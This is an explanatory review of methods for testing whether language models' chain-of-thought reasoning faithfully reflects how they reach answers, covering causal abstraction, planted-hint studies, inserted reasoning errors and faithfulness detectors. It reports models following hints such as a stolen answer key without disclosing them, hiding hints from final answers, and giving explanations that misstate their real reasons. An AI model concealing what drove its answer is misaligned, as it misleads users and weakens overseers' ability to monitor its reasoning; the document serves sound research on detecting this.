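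Paul and colleagues measured the effects as differences in accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56.3 points and a direct effect of 1.0, so it relied almost entirely on the reasoning. GPT-4 had an indirect effect of 21.0 and a direct effect of 30.0. On StrategyQA, the source of the Poseidon question, GPT-4 had the larger indirect effect, 40.0 points against ChatGPT's 15.3, so neither model was more faithful on both tasks.

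A small indirect effect doesn't mean that a model made no use of its own reasoning in the ordinary run. The model may have corrected for reasoning about Neptune that doesn't fit a question about Vulcan, just as it may correct a false step in a sum. For models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, the reasoning came from GPT-4, so the results describe how those models respond to another model's text.

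The same paper introduces FRODO, a method for training small models to rely more on their reasoning. One model learns to write reasoning through training that favours correct chains over counterfactual ones. A second learns to answer from the reasoning it receives, even when that reasoning has been altered and leads to a wrong answer. FRODO raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points over standard training, and the models also responded better to altered reasoning.

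Ye and colleagues list FRODO among white-box approaches and describe it as mediation analysis. The white-box label fits FRODO's training, which changes a model's weights and uses its logits, but not the mediation analysis, which needs only questions, reasoning and answers. Paul and colleagues ran that analysis on ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI had not released. It needs less access than Ye and colleagues' own method because it doesn't use logits.

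The test needs a predefined causal structure, but one that is easy to specify. The model computes its answer from the preceding text, and the researcher controls both parts of that text, so the order of the text determines the direction of the causal arrows. The structure's main weakness is that it treats all the reasoning as a single variable.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

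Causal abstraction uses a more ambitious structure, a small algorithm that the network may be running internally. The algorithm counts as a good simplification if changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = *a* + *b*, holds *c* separately, and then computes S + *c*. An interchange intervention tests this hypothesis as follows, with inputs slightly different from the Lab's.

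1. Choose a place in the network that might hold S, say layer 10 at the last token.
2. Work out the prediction on paper. In 4 + 5 + 6, S is 9. Insert that into 1 + 2 + 3, where S would normally be 3, and the hypothesis predicts 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and save the activations at the chosen place.
4. Run it on 1 + 2 + 3, overwrite the activations there with the saved ones, and read the answer.

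An answer of 12 matches the prediction. If the answer stayed at 6, the swap would have had no effect, and if it rose to 15, the chosen place would seem to hold the whole sum.

However, the 12 doesn't show which two numbers the network adds first. A network that first adds *b* and *c* could also produce it, since 5 + 6 = 11 and 1 + 11 = 12, and so could one that first adds *a* and *c*. Using activations from 4 + 7 + 9 would distinguish these hypotheses, because the answer would be 14 if the place holds *a* + *b*, 17 if it holds *b* + *c* and 15 if it holds *a* + *c*.

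Researchers therefore run many swaps and report a match rate, which they call interchange intervention accuracy:

match rate = swaps where the network gives the predicted answer / all swaps tried

A rate of 1 over every possible swap means that the network and the hypothesis respond identically, but researchers can usually test only a random sample of swaps. The rate counts only the network's top answer, regardless of how narrowly it beats the alternatives. Researchers also need to compare the rate with chance, which is about 50% for a task with two equally common answers.

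A network might spread S over hundreds of activations that also carry other information. Distributed alignment search deals with this by learning a map φ that converts the activations *h* into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold S. The researcher swaps those coordinates and converts the result back into activations:

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with the coordinates for S taken from the other run)

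Training adjusts φ, but not the network, until the answers after swapping agree with the hypothesis as often as possible.

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats a hypothesis as a claim about which activations a researcher can replace with activations from other inputs without affecting the model's behaviour. If the hypothesis is that the chosen place holds only *a* + *b*, the researcher can run the model on 1 + 2 + 3 and replace the activations there with those from 2 + 1 + 8. The answer should still be 6, because the first two numbers add up to 3 in both. Activations that play no part in the hypothesis can come from any input. If the answer changes, the hypothesis has left out something the model uses.

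*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) brings activation patching, mediation analysis and causal scrubbing into one mathematical framework, which also allows for degrees of faithfulness. The methods still differ in that a researcher can patch activations without any hypothesis about S, but must come up with one before calculating a match rate.

Researchers can also build the structure into a network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes training a network so that swaps inside it have the effects a given causal model predicts. Ye and colleagues class this kind of training as a white-box approach, and it needs both architectural access and a predefined structure. Because it produces a new network, it can't establish whether an existing model's explanations were faithful.

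### Many explanations for one network

A perfect match rate would identify the mechanism only if no rival hypothesis could also achieve it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rivals in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

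They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates, consistently with their activations, in about 536 ways on average, which made 45,543 explanations in total. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and together they fit it in 159 different ways.

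As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect fit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

One reply is that explanations needn't be unique as long as they help people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. This reply is reasonable for someone who wants to control a model, but it is less satisfying as a test of faithfulness, because a user who reads that the model first added *a* and *b* wants to know whether it did.

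Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, simplicity never narrowed the candidates to one, and they ask why one extra node should rule out a completely different explanation. They see more promise in checking each explanation against several criteria, and in stricter tests that require it to account for all of a network's states, including those it would otherwise leave out.

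Another fair objection is that these networks are tiny. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so few swaps could separate rival hypotheses. Three-number addition allows many more, such as the swap from 4 + 7 + 9. But extra inputs won't help if a network holds the same sum in two places. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large language models should show why.

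### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a different objection, which concerns the learned map φ. They prove that if φ can be as complicated as the researcher likes, any algorithm fits any network perfectly under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- The activations at every layer still identify the input exactly.
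- At every layer, some set of activations would produce any given output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The three-number example illustrates why. If the activations identify the input, a sufficiently flexible map can itself compute *a* + *b* = 9 from the activations for 4 + 5 + 6. After the swap, it can produce whatever activations make the network output 12. The match rate would be perfect even if the network had never computed *a* + *b*.

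Sutter and colleagues showed that researchers can find such maps in practice. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their hypothesis had one internal variable, for the order in which the names recur. With a non-linear map, the match rate reached 100% even in untrained models with random weights. One model began to do the task well only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map had a nearly perfect match rate throughout training.

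The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not perform elaborate calculations on them. These fitted the random models much less well, and their match rate rose roughly as the model's ability did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may also have been performing part of the computation. Growing evidence also suggests that models encode some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss.

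Researchers can also test the map on new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher can learn it from limited data or that it will work on other inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the match rate was low. A high match rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports how flexible the map was and the match rates on unfamiliar inputs and on a random network. Plain patching avoids this problem because it copies activations without a learned map.

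### What a record of predictions can settle

Some counterfactual questions concern features that people recognise in the input, such as a smile in a photograph. In *From Black-box to Causal-box*, Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) ask when data on a model's inputs and predictions are enough to answer them. In their main example, a model that judges whether faces are attractive predicts "attractive" for a photograph of a smiling man with high cheekbones. The counterfactual question is whether it would still do so if he had not been smiling.

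They call a class of models causally interpretable for a question if any two models in the class that agree on all the data also agree on the answer. Let W be the features that the question changes, T the features that the models use to make predictions, and ND(W) the features that W does not affect. Their theorem is that the class is causally interpretable for the question if and only if

T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W)

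The models may use any feature, including the one that the question changes, except those that the changed feature affects. Smiling raises the cheekbones, so if the question changes whether someone is smiling, models that use cheekbones fail this condition.

To show why, Hwang and colleagues construct two versions of the world that produce the same data. In both, 60% of smiling people and 30% of unsmiling people have high cheekbones, and the model predicts "attractive" for anyone who is smiling or has high cheekbones. In the first version, whether a person has high cheekbones when smiling is unrelated to whether they would have them otherwise, so this man has a 30% chance of still having high cheekbones without the smile. In the second, some people are more prone to high cheekbones whether they smile or not. His high cheekbones make it more likely that he is one of them, so his chance is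 50%. It is impossible to tell from the data which version is right, and the model's prediction for him without the smile depends on it.

If the models use only smiling, S, and gender, F, the question has a definite answer:

P(Ŷ_{S=0} | x) = Σ_f P(Ŷ | S = 0, F = f) P(F = f | x)

The researcher estimates the person's gender from the photograph x, sets smiling to "no" and looks up the prediction Ŷ for that combination.

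For this, the researcher needs to know only which features smiling affects, not the full causal graph. The other features keep their actual values when the smile is removed, so their causes and any hidden factors connecting them don't matter. The result assumes that the researcher has labels for the features, that the models base their predictions only on these features, and that a classifier can recognise them accurately. Any errors the classifier makes carry over into the result.

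The condition can also lower predictive accuracy. In an experiment with images of coloured digits, the model that used every feature predicted best but gave poor estimates of what would happen if the digit changed.

A model that works directly from the photograph is never causally interpretable in this sense, because every feature affects the photograph. A language model that reads raw text seems to be in the same position if the researcher has only a record of its past answers. But this doesn't rule out behavioural counterfactuals, in which the researcher changes the prompt and observes the answer instead of inferring it from old data.

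Writing the prompt then becomes the difficult part. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model would have given a patient different advice if the patient had smoked. Changing "non-smoker" to "smoker" in the notes is easy, but smoking might also have changed the patient's cough and lung test results. If the researcher leaves those alone, the test measures the effect of the word. To measure the effect of being a smoker, the researcher has to decide what else in the notes would be different, which takes some of the same causal knowledge that the theorem requires.

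### The structure in text edits

To corrupt one step of a model's reasoning, a researcher also has to decide in advance where steps begin and end, what order they come in and what counts as a corruption. For their test of this kind, Ye and colleagues chose tasks with explicit steps and wrote a separate rule for each, such as putting a wrong result into a calculation or replacing one entity with another in a logic problem. They rejected edits that changed the length by more than two tokens or made the text much less predictable to the model. They acknowledge that dividing freer-form reasoning into steps would require a different method.

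Researchers could disagree about how to test even a short chain of thought. "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9" could be one step or three. Changing 15 to 16 leaves the carry correct, while changing it to 25 makes the carry wrong too. Researchers who delete everything after the corrupted step, as Ye and colleagues do, treat the chain as a single line in which each step leads to the next. But 3 + 5 doesn't depend on 6 + 9, and the two could have come in either order.

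Plain activation patching needs none of these decisions, but Ye and colleagues' own method does need a predefined causal structure. That requirement therefore doesn't separate white-box methods from theirs, although the "or" in their sentence makes it hard to fault.

These tests assume much less structure than a hypothesis about S does. A reader can check where the reasoning steps begin and end, but can't tell from the text whether a model computed *a* + *b*. However, a misplaced step boundary is harder to detect from the results than a wrong hypothesis about S, which should produce a low match rate if the map is suitably restricted. The test still produces a score when a boundary is misplaced, and the researcher can't detect the mistake from that score without dividing the text differently and running the test again.

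## Tests that edit the text and watch the answer

Behavioural counterfactual tests change some text and compare the model's outputs, so they need no access to its internals. The tester can edit the prompt, for example by adding a hint or altering a fact, or edit the chain of thought, for example by inserting a mistake. In a related test, an observer reads the model's explanation of one answer and tries to predict the model's answer to a similar question.

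| Change | Held fixed | Read off | Question addressed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a hint to the prompt | The question | The answer, and whether the reasoning mentions the hint | Input influence, disclosure | Text in and out, visible reasoning |
| Delete or alter a fact in the prompt | The rest of the prompt | The answer | Input influence | Text in and out |
| Cut the reasoning short | The question and the earlier steps | The answer | Step influence | Prefill |
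| Insert a mistake in the reasoning | The question and the earlier steps | The answer and any later reasoning | Step influence, sometimes route | Prefill |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | The question and the meaning of the steps | The answer | Influence of a step's wording | Prefill |
| Resample a step | The question and everything before the step | How often each answer appears | Step influence | Prefill, with many runs |
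| Give an observer a new case | The model and its explanation of the first case | Whether the observer predicts the model's answer | Input influence, disclosure | Text in and out |

None of these tests needs logits, but logits can make them more sensitive by showing a loss of confidence too small to change the answer. Ye and colleagues' measure, normalized logit difference decay, relies on this.

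### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced hint tests in 2023, adding features to prompts to favour a particular answer. Models followed these hints without mentioning them in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions for two models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* reports that when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) cites a range of 1 to 20% from Chen and colleagues, perhaps because the rate varied between hints and the higher figures are averages.

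In *Lie to Me*, Richard Young extended the test to twelve open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer, and found 10,276 such cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

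It did in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were most open about the stolen answer key (79.4%), less about the professor (53.9%), and least about the earlier conversation (35.5%).

These rates depend heavily on the judge. Young also tried a procedure that first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The phrase search accepts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model that writes that the professor favours B, works through the problem anyway and settles on B would pass the phrase search but could fail with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under one procedure and seventh under the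 other, although Young writes that the models' relative rankings are stable across the two.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its score in the earlier one. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed and that his judge applied a broader definition. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so comparing rates between studies is risky.

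The result also depends on which text the researcher can see. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A researcher who saw only that model's final answers would conclude that it never discloses a hint. Young describes the gap as suppression, but a final answer might omit the hint just because the answer is short.

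### Mistakes planted in the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, edited the reasoning instead of the prompt. They cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them or added mistakes to them, and found that the effect on Claude models' answers varied widely between tasks.

For 36 + 59, a researcher could stop the model after "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" and ask for the answer. If it answers 95, it didn't need to write out the remaining step, though it may still use that step when it is there. The researcher could also paraphrase the first step as "the units make fifteen". If that changed the answer, the answer must have depended on the step's exact wording, not just its meaning.

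A changed answer shows that the reasoning had an effect, but the model's output as a whole may still make no sense. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, therefore set two conditions. They had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems. They put this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue. A judge model then recorded the stance of each part of the output, meaning the answer it supports.

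The first condition is stance consistency. Each part must support the same answer as the part before it, or else say explicitly what was wrong with the earlier part. The second is causal influence, which requires the inserted argument to change the stance of either the model's later reasoning or its final answer. With *o* for the original output and *o′* for the output after the insertion:

faithful = χ(o) × χ(o′) × κ(o, o′)

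Here χ is 1 if an output is consistent, κ is 1 if the insertion had an influence, and each is 0 otherwise. Han and colleagues score only the problems where the inserted argument and the model's original reasoning support different answers.

Suppose the model originally answers 95, and the inserted argument claims that 6 + 9 is 16 and the total is 96.

| How the model continues | Consistent | Influenced | Faithful under the formula |
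|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the 16 and answers 96 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons towards 96, then answers 95 without comment | No | Yes | No |
| Points out that 6 + 9 is 15 and answers 95 | Yes | No | No |

The last row shows a weakness in the test. A model that openly corrects the mistake fails, because its reasoning and answer both match the original run. Yet many users would want the model to do this, and the written correction may accurately describe why it rejected 96.

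About half of the outputs from twelve open models were faithful by this standard. Scores ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. By task, they were lowest for writing code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest for legal questions (70%). Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to fix a mathematical error before it can finish, which encourages silent corrections. But a lack of influence accounted for more than half of the failures in both code and mathematics, and some of those may have been open corrections.

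The same doubt applies to Han and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning that mainly rewards correct answers can make reasoning less faithful. After this training, the score of a model that had already learned from worked examples fell from 60% to 46% in one model family and from 61% to 51% in another. But in the first family, about 69% of the trained model's failures came from a lack of influence, so the model may partly have become better at catching planted mistakes.

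Without the insertions, Qwen3-32B's outputs were consistent 99% of the time, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect what the insertions revealed.

### Removing one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty test individual steps without prefill. They ask a model to think step by step and split its reply into sentences. They then ask the question again in a new prompt that includes the reply, leaving out one sentence at a time. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that produce the original answer when the model sees only the question and that sentence.

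score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If a reply has six sentences, two of which change the answer when removed one at a time, and one of the six is enough on its own to produce the answer, the score is 2/6 × 5/6 ≈ 0.28. A reply with *n* sentences takes 2*n* + 3 further queries, including three with the sentences shuffled. This costs $1 to $2 per model and task, so Basu and Chakraborty could test sixteen models, including several whose weights are not public.

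One task was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% and a sufficiency of 98.2%, for a score of nearly zero. o4-mini had a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of 1.6%, for a score of 0.87. Basu and Chakraborty call GPT-5.4's reasoning decorative and o4-mini's genuine, and attribute the difference to reinforcement learning.

The numbers are weak evidence for either label. Each new prompt includes the review, so GPT-5.4 can read the words "very, very slow" there whichever sentence is removed. A low necessity shows that the model can answer without a sentence, not that it ignored the sentence in the original run. Basu and Chakraborty reject the possibility that the model has several independent routes to the answer, because they say a necessity of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 of them. But their own inequality says that necessity is at most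 1 divided by the number of routes, so 1,000 is the maximum, not the minimum. Necessity can be zero with only two routes, and the review itself provides one.

Given the review and one sentence of its own reasoning, o4-mini matched its original answer only 1.6% of the time, although guessing between the two possible answers would match about half the time. This may be because the software often failed to find an answer in the reply and counted the failure as a change. When Basu and Chakraborty corrected answer extraction for another task, sorting news stories by topic, Claude Opus's necessity fell from 73% to 3.5%.

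These problems concern scoring and interpretation, and more access would not fix them. Anyone with a text interface can still check whether the answer changes when a sentence is removed. However, a test that reads only the final answer misses any effect too small to change it.

### Reasoning the model would not have written

The main objection to all these edits is that they give the model reasoning it would not have produced. A model that never writes "6 + 9 = 16" may treat it as someone else's mistake. Its response then shows how it handles others' errors, which may differ from how it uses its own steps.

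This happened when Han and colleagues tried their test on two closed models. The models' interfaces did not let them write the start of the reasoning, so they presented the flawed argument as an earlier reply and asked the model to continue. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87% and GPT-5.1 scored 13%, largely because GPT-5.1 treated the argument as someone else's. Claude sometimes did this too, and in one example corrected what it called the user's reasoning. Han and colleagues left both models out of their main comparison. Basu and Chakraborty's proof that necessity measures a causal effect faces the same difficulty, because it assumes that the model accepts the shortened reasoning as genuine.

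Researchers can make edits less conspicuous, as Ye and colleagues did by rejecting those that the model found too surprising. Resampling goes further and lets the model write the alternatives itself:

1. Cut the reasoning just before the step in question.
2. Let the model continue from there many times, with random draws choosing the tokens.
3. Group the continuations by what the model wrote in place of the original step.
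4. Compare how often each group reaches each answer.

Suppose the model writes "6 + 9 = 15" in 80 of 100 continuations and rounds 59 up to 60 in the other 20. If 79 of the first group and 19 of the second give 95 as the answer, the rates are 99% and 95%, so the choice of step makes little difference to the answer. The text before the cut is always the same and only chance determines which step follows, so any reliable difference between the groups is an effect of the step. That effect includes whatever the step leads the model to write afterwards.

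Bogdan and colleagues used this approach in *Thought Anchors* (2025), with 100 continuations. According to Basu and Chakraborty, the approach identified sentences in which the model plans or backtracks.

Resampling answers the objection, but it takes many runs and an interface that lets the model continue from partial reasoning. It can't test a step that the model always writes, because there is no second group to compare. It also doesn't establish how the model reaches its answer. If both groups reach 95, the model may be calculating the sum from the question each time, or it may be following two different written methods that both work.

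### Explanations that help an observer predict

Edits to prompts can also be unnatural. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied an earlier editing method to records of breast cancer patients, but the edited records were medically inconsistent. They instead used pairs of real records that differed in at most two features.

Their test is a form of counterfactual simulatability, the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model says it predicted heart disease because of a patient's age, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that observers might predict correctly from their own knowledge of the world, without using the explanation. They can also fail because the explanation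 leaves out something they need to know. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. The explanation doesn't tell the observer whether the model will say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because that depends on what the model believes a dollar bill weighs.

Mayne and colleagues therefore have each observer, which is another language model, predict the answer both with and without the explanation. They report the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

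gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 out of a possible 0.30, or 33%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. It averaged 43% for predicting diabetes but 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should spare. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than swerve into four women, and gave a preference for not intervening as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers.

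Mayne and colleagues think this test will stay useful longer than planted hints, because they expect models to stop following hints as they improve. In *Lie to Me*, the six hints still changed 20% to 45% of the open-weight models' answers on average, depending on the model.

A positive gain doesn't show that the explanation reports anything about the model's own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Mayne and colleagues see the difference as evidence of self-knowledge, and it may be. But roughly nine-tenths of the gain came from information that another capable model could supply.

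In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied the same measure to chains of thought from three smaller models. Reading the reasoning made observers 2 to 3 points less accurate when the model's answer changed, so the overall gain came from cases where the answer stayed the same. An explanation that simply persuaded observers to expect the same answer again could produce this pattern, and it would help least in the cases where a reader most needs it.

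They also trained the models to reason more briefly. This lowered the gain in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models' answers became less consistent, and an observer can't predict answers that vary from run to run, however good the explanation. One model originally predicted diabetes almost entirely from glucose levels. After training, it still identified glucose as the main risk factor in its reasoning, but its answers followed glucose less reliably, and the gain fell from 77% to 12%.

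### Checking an explanation by experiment

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Anthropic researchers Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automate the search for explanations of a model's behaviour and the experiments that test them. They run the model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users. An investigating model looks for unexpected behaviour in the replies, proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. A separate model judges how well the experiments support the explanation.

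In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short function that generates random numbers. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but it could return numbers larger than "max". With "max" set to 10 and "min" to 2, it returned numbers from 2 to 11, while the model said 2 to 9. The model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which is good evidence that the names had misled it. In another case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because a character had a line about being "hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when the line said "love" instead.

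Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effect of each edit, not on the written explanations, many of which probably leave out a cause or get one partly wrong. They count a claim that an edit matters as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15, and they leave out edits in between. They also filter out edits that change several things at once, and behaviour that shifts for no apparent reason, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a minor rewording.

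An investigation costs about $1 to $2 and requires only sending prompts and reading replies. It shows which part of the prompt matters, but not what the model computes internally. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that most of the behaviours the method has found so far are fairly simple. If a model has a suspicion that it never puts into words, there may be no edit to the prompt that removes only that suspicion.

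The experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved on new cases and on planted hints, which the training had not included. However, a different model trained on the same data predicted the original model's behaviour just as well as the original did. This result gives no sign of the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues inferred, though their test used free-form explanations instead of yes-or-no predictions. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a later project that reused the method on 4,000 user prompts to produce training data for another model.

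### When the test gives a different verdict

Someone reading a single chain of thought needs to know whether that chain is faithful, not how faithful the model is on average. Programs that judge individual chains are called faithfulness detectors. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven detectors, each of which edits the reasoning, analyses logits or asks another model to judge. It checked their verdicts against labels from two experts, who examined more than 1,000 chains and found over 300 unfaithful. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step.

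Those labels are a questionable standard, because Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people can't recognise faithfulness by reading also applies to experts. A model may compute a step internally without writing it down.

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors still work when conditions such as the language, subject or model change. It evaluated six types of detector on 14,996 chains of thought from eight model families, and measured accuracy with AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Every existing detector's AUROC fell by at least 0.15 under unfamiliar conditions, and one fell from 0.77 to 0.48 when the language changed.

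They also made changes that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing the reasoning, and counted how often the verdict changed. They had predicted that these changes would reverse more than 25% of verdicts, but the figure was 5 to 7% for two of the detectors, including their own. More than 80% of the instability came from random variation between repeated runs. Their own detector, which reads hidden states, changed its verdict much less often than the best single-run alternative, but combining four runs of a detector nearly closed the gap. The simple remedy is to run a test several times before relying on its verdict about one chain of thought.

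### The case for judging from text alone

Han and colleagues defend a notion of faithfulness that depends only on what a model writes. A complete account of the model's reasoning would have to interpret all of its activations, which nobody can do, and researchers don't agree on how to define faithfulness. Methods that examine activations also require access that most users lack and are often specific to one architecture. A text-based test works the same way for different models and examines the part of the process that users see.

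RFEval treats a chain of thought as a single block because users tend to read it as one justification for the answer. Dividing it into steps is also unreliable, because models format their reasoning differently. When Han and colleagues tried scoring two models step by step, the scores fell from 58% to 31% and from 73% to 47%, since a longer chain has more places to fail. The ranking of tasks stayed broadly similar.

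This standard is sensible for someone deciding whether to rely on a written argument. If the model's answer contradicts its written reasoning and the text doesn't acknowledge the contradiction, the reasoning is a poor guide to the answer, regardless of the model's internal computation.

Such a test can't show which mechanism the model uses, however. Mohammad and colleagues prove that if two mechanisms respond identically to every intervention in a test, no detector that sees only those responses can tell them apart, even if one uses its written reasoning and the other does not. A model could pass RFEval by following the inserted 16 to an answer of 96 but, when its reasoning is left unedited, still add 36 and 59 by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately.

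## Measuring a reasoning step's influence from output logits

Running a model many times can reveal a small loss of confidence that a single answer would hide, but it takes a lot of runs. Suppose a model answers 95 to 36 + 59 in 95% of runs, and in 93% of runs after a researcher corrupts one step of its reasoning. With *n* runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) / n]

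The 2-point gap, from 95% before the corruption to 93% after it, reaches two standard errors only with about 1,100 samples per condition. If the answer is the next token, a single reading of its log-probability in each condition gives the rate directly (−0.051 before and −0.073 after).

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's influence by sampling. They cut a chain of thought before and after the step, had the model complete it 50 times from each point, and compared how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote, in similar wording, that there might be an error. The first of these sentences left the rate unchanged, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Fifty runs are enough to detect a jump of that size, but not a difference between 95% and 93%, which is less than half a standard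 error.

Testing hundreds of steps in a long chain one by one produces many false positives, and the usual correction makes real effects harder to detect. Du and colleagues instead looked for lasting shifts along the chain, and counted a step as consequential only if it was at least 95% likely to have moved the rate by more than 10 points. They also left out responses of more than 600 steps to limit computation, since a 600-step response would already take 30,000 continuations.

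A log-probability takes less compute than the rate that Du and colleagues estimate, but it can't replace that rate because it measures something slightly different. The log-probability gives the chance that the model produces 95 if it has to answer now, while the rate is the chance that it reaches 95 after continuing its reasoning. A corrupted step can lower the first chance without changing the second if the model would have corrected the error later.

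### Normalized logit difference decay

The measure of Ye and colleagues, normalized logit difference decay (NLDD), expresses how much of the logit margin the model loses when a researcher corrupts one step of its reasoning, step *k*:

1. Give the model the question and the intact reasoning, and read the margin at the point where the answer begins.
2. Replace step *k* with a corrupted version, delete every later step, and read the margin again.
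3. Divide the loss by the size of the original margin:

NLDD = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|

In the chain "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9", the researcher changes the first step to "6 + 9 = 16", deletes the later steps and asks the model for the answer. The figures are invented, and the strongest wrong token may differ between the two rows.

| | Log-probability of 95 | Log-probability of the strongest wrong token | Margin |
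|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.05 | −3.05 | 3 |
| Corrupted | −0.60 | −1.35 | 0.75 |

NLDD is 100 × (3 − 0.75) / 3 = 75. The probability of the answer 95 has dropped from about 95% to 55%, but it is still the most likely answer, so a test that compared only the top answers would find no effect.

A score of 0 means the corruption left the margin unchanged. At 100 the right and wrong tokens are tied, and above 100 the wrong one is ahead. The score is negative if the corruption raises the margin. For example, if the margin rises from 2 to 3, NLDD is 100 × (2 − 3) / 2 = −50, so the model became more confident in the right answer when its reasoning got worse. The denominator uses the absolute value so that a positive score still means the corruption lowered the margin when the model was wrong to begin with. A margin that falls from −2 to −2.25, for instance, gives 12.5.

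### The access it needs

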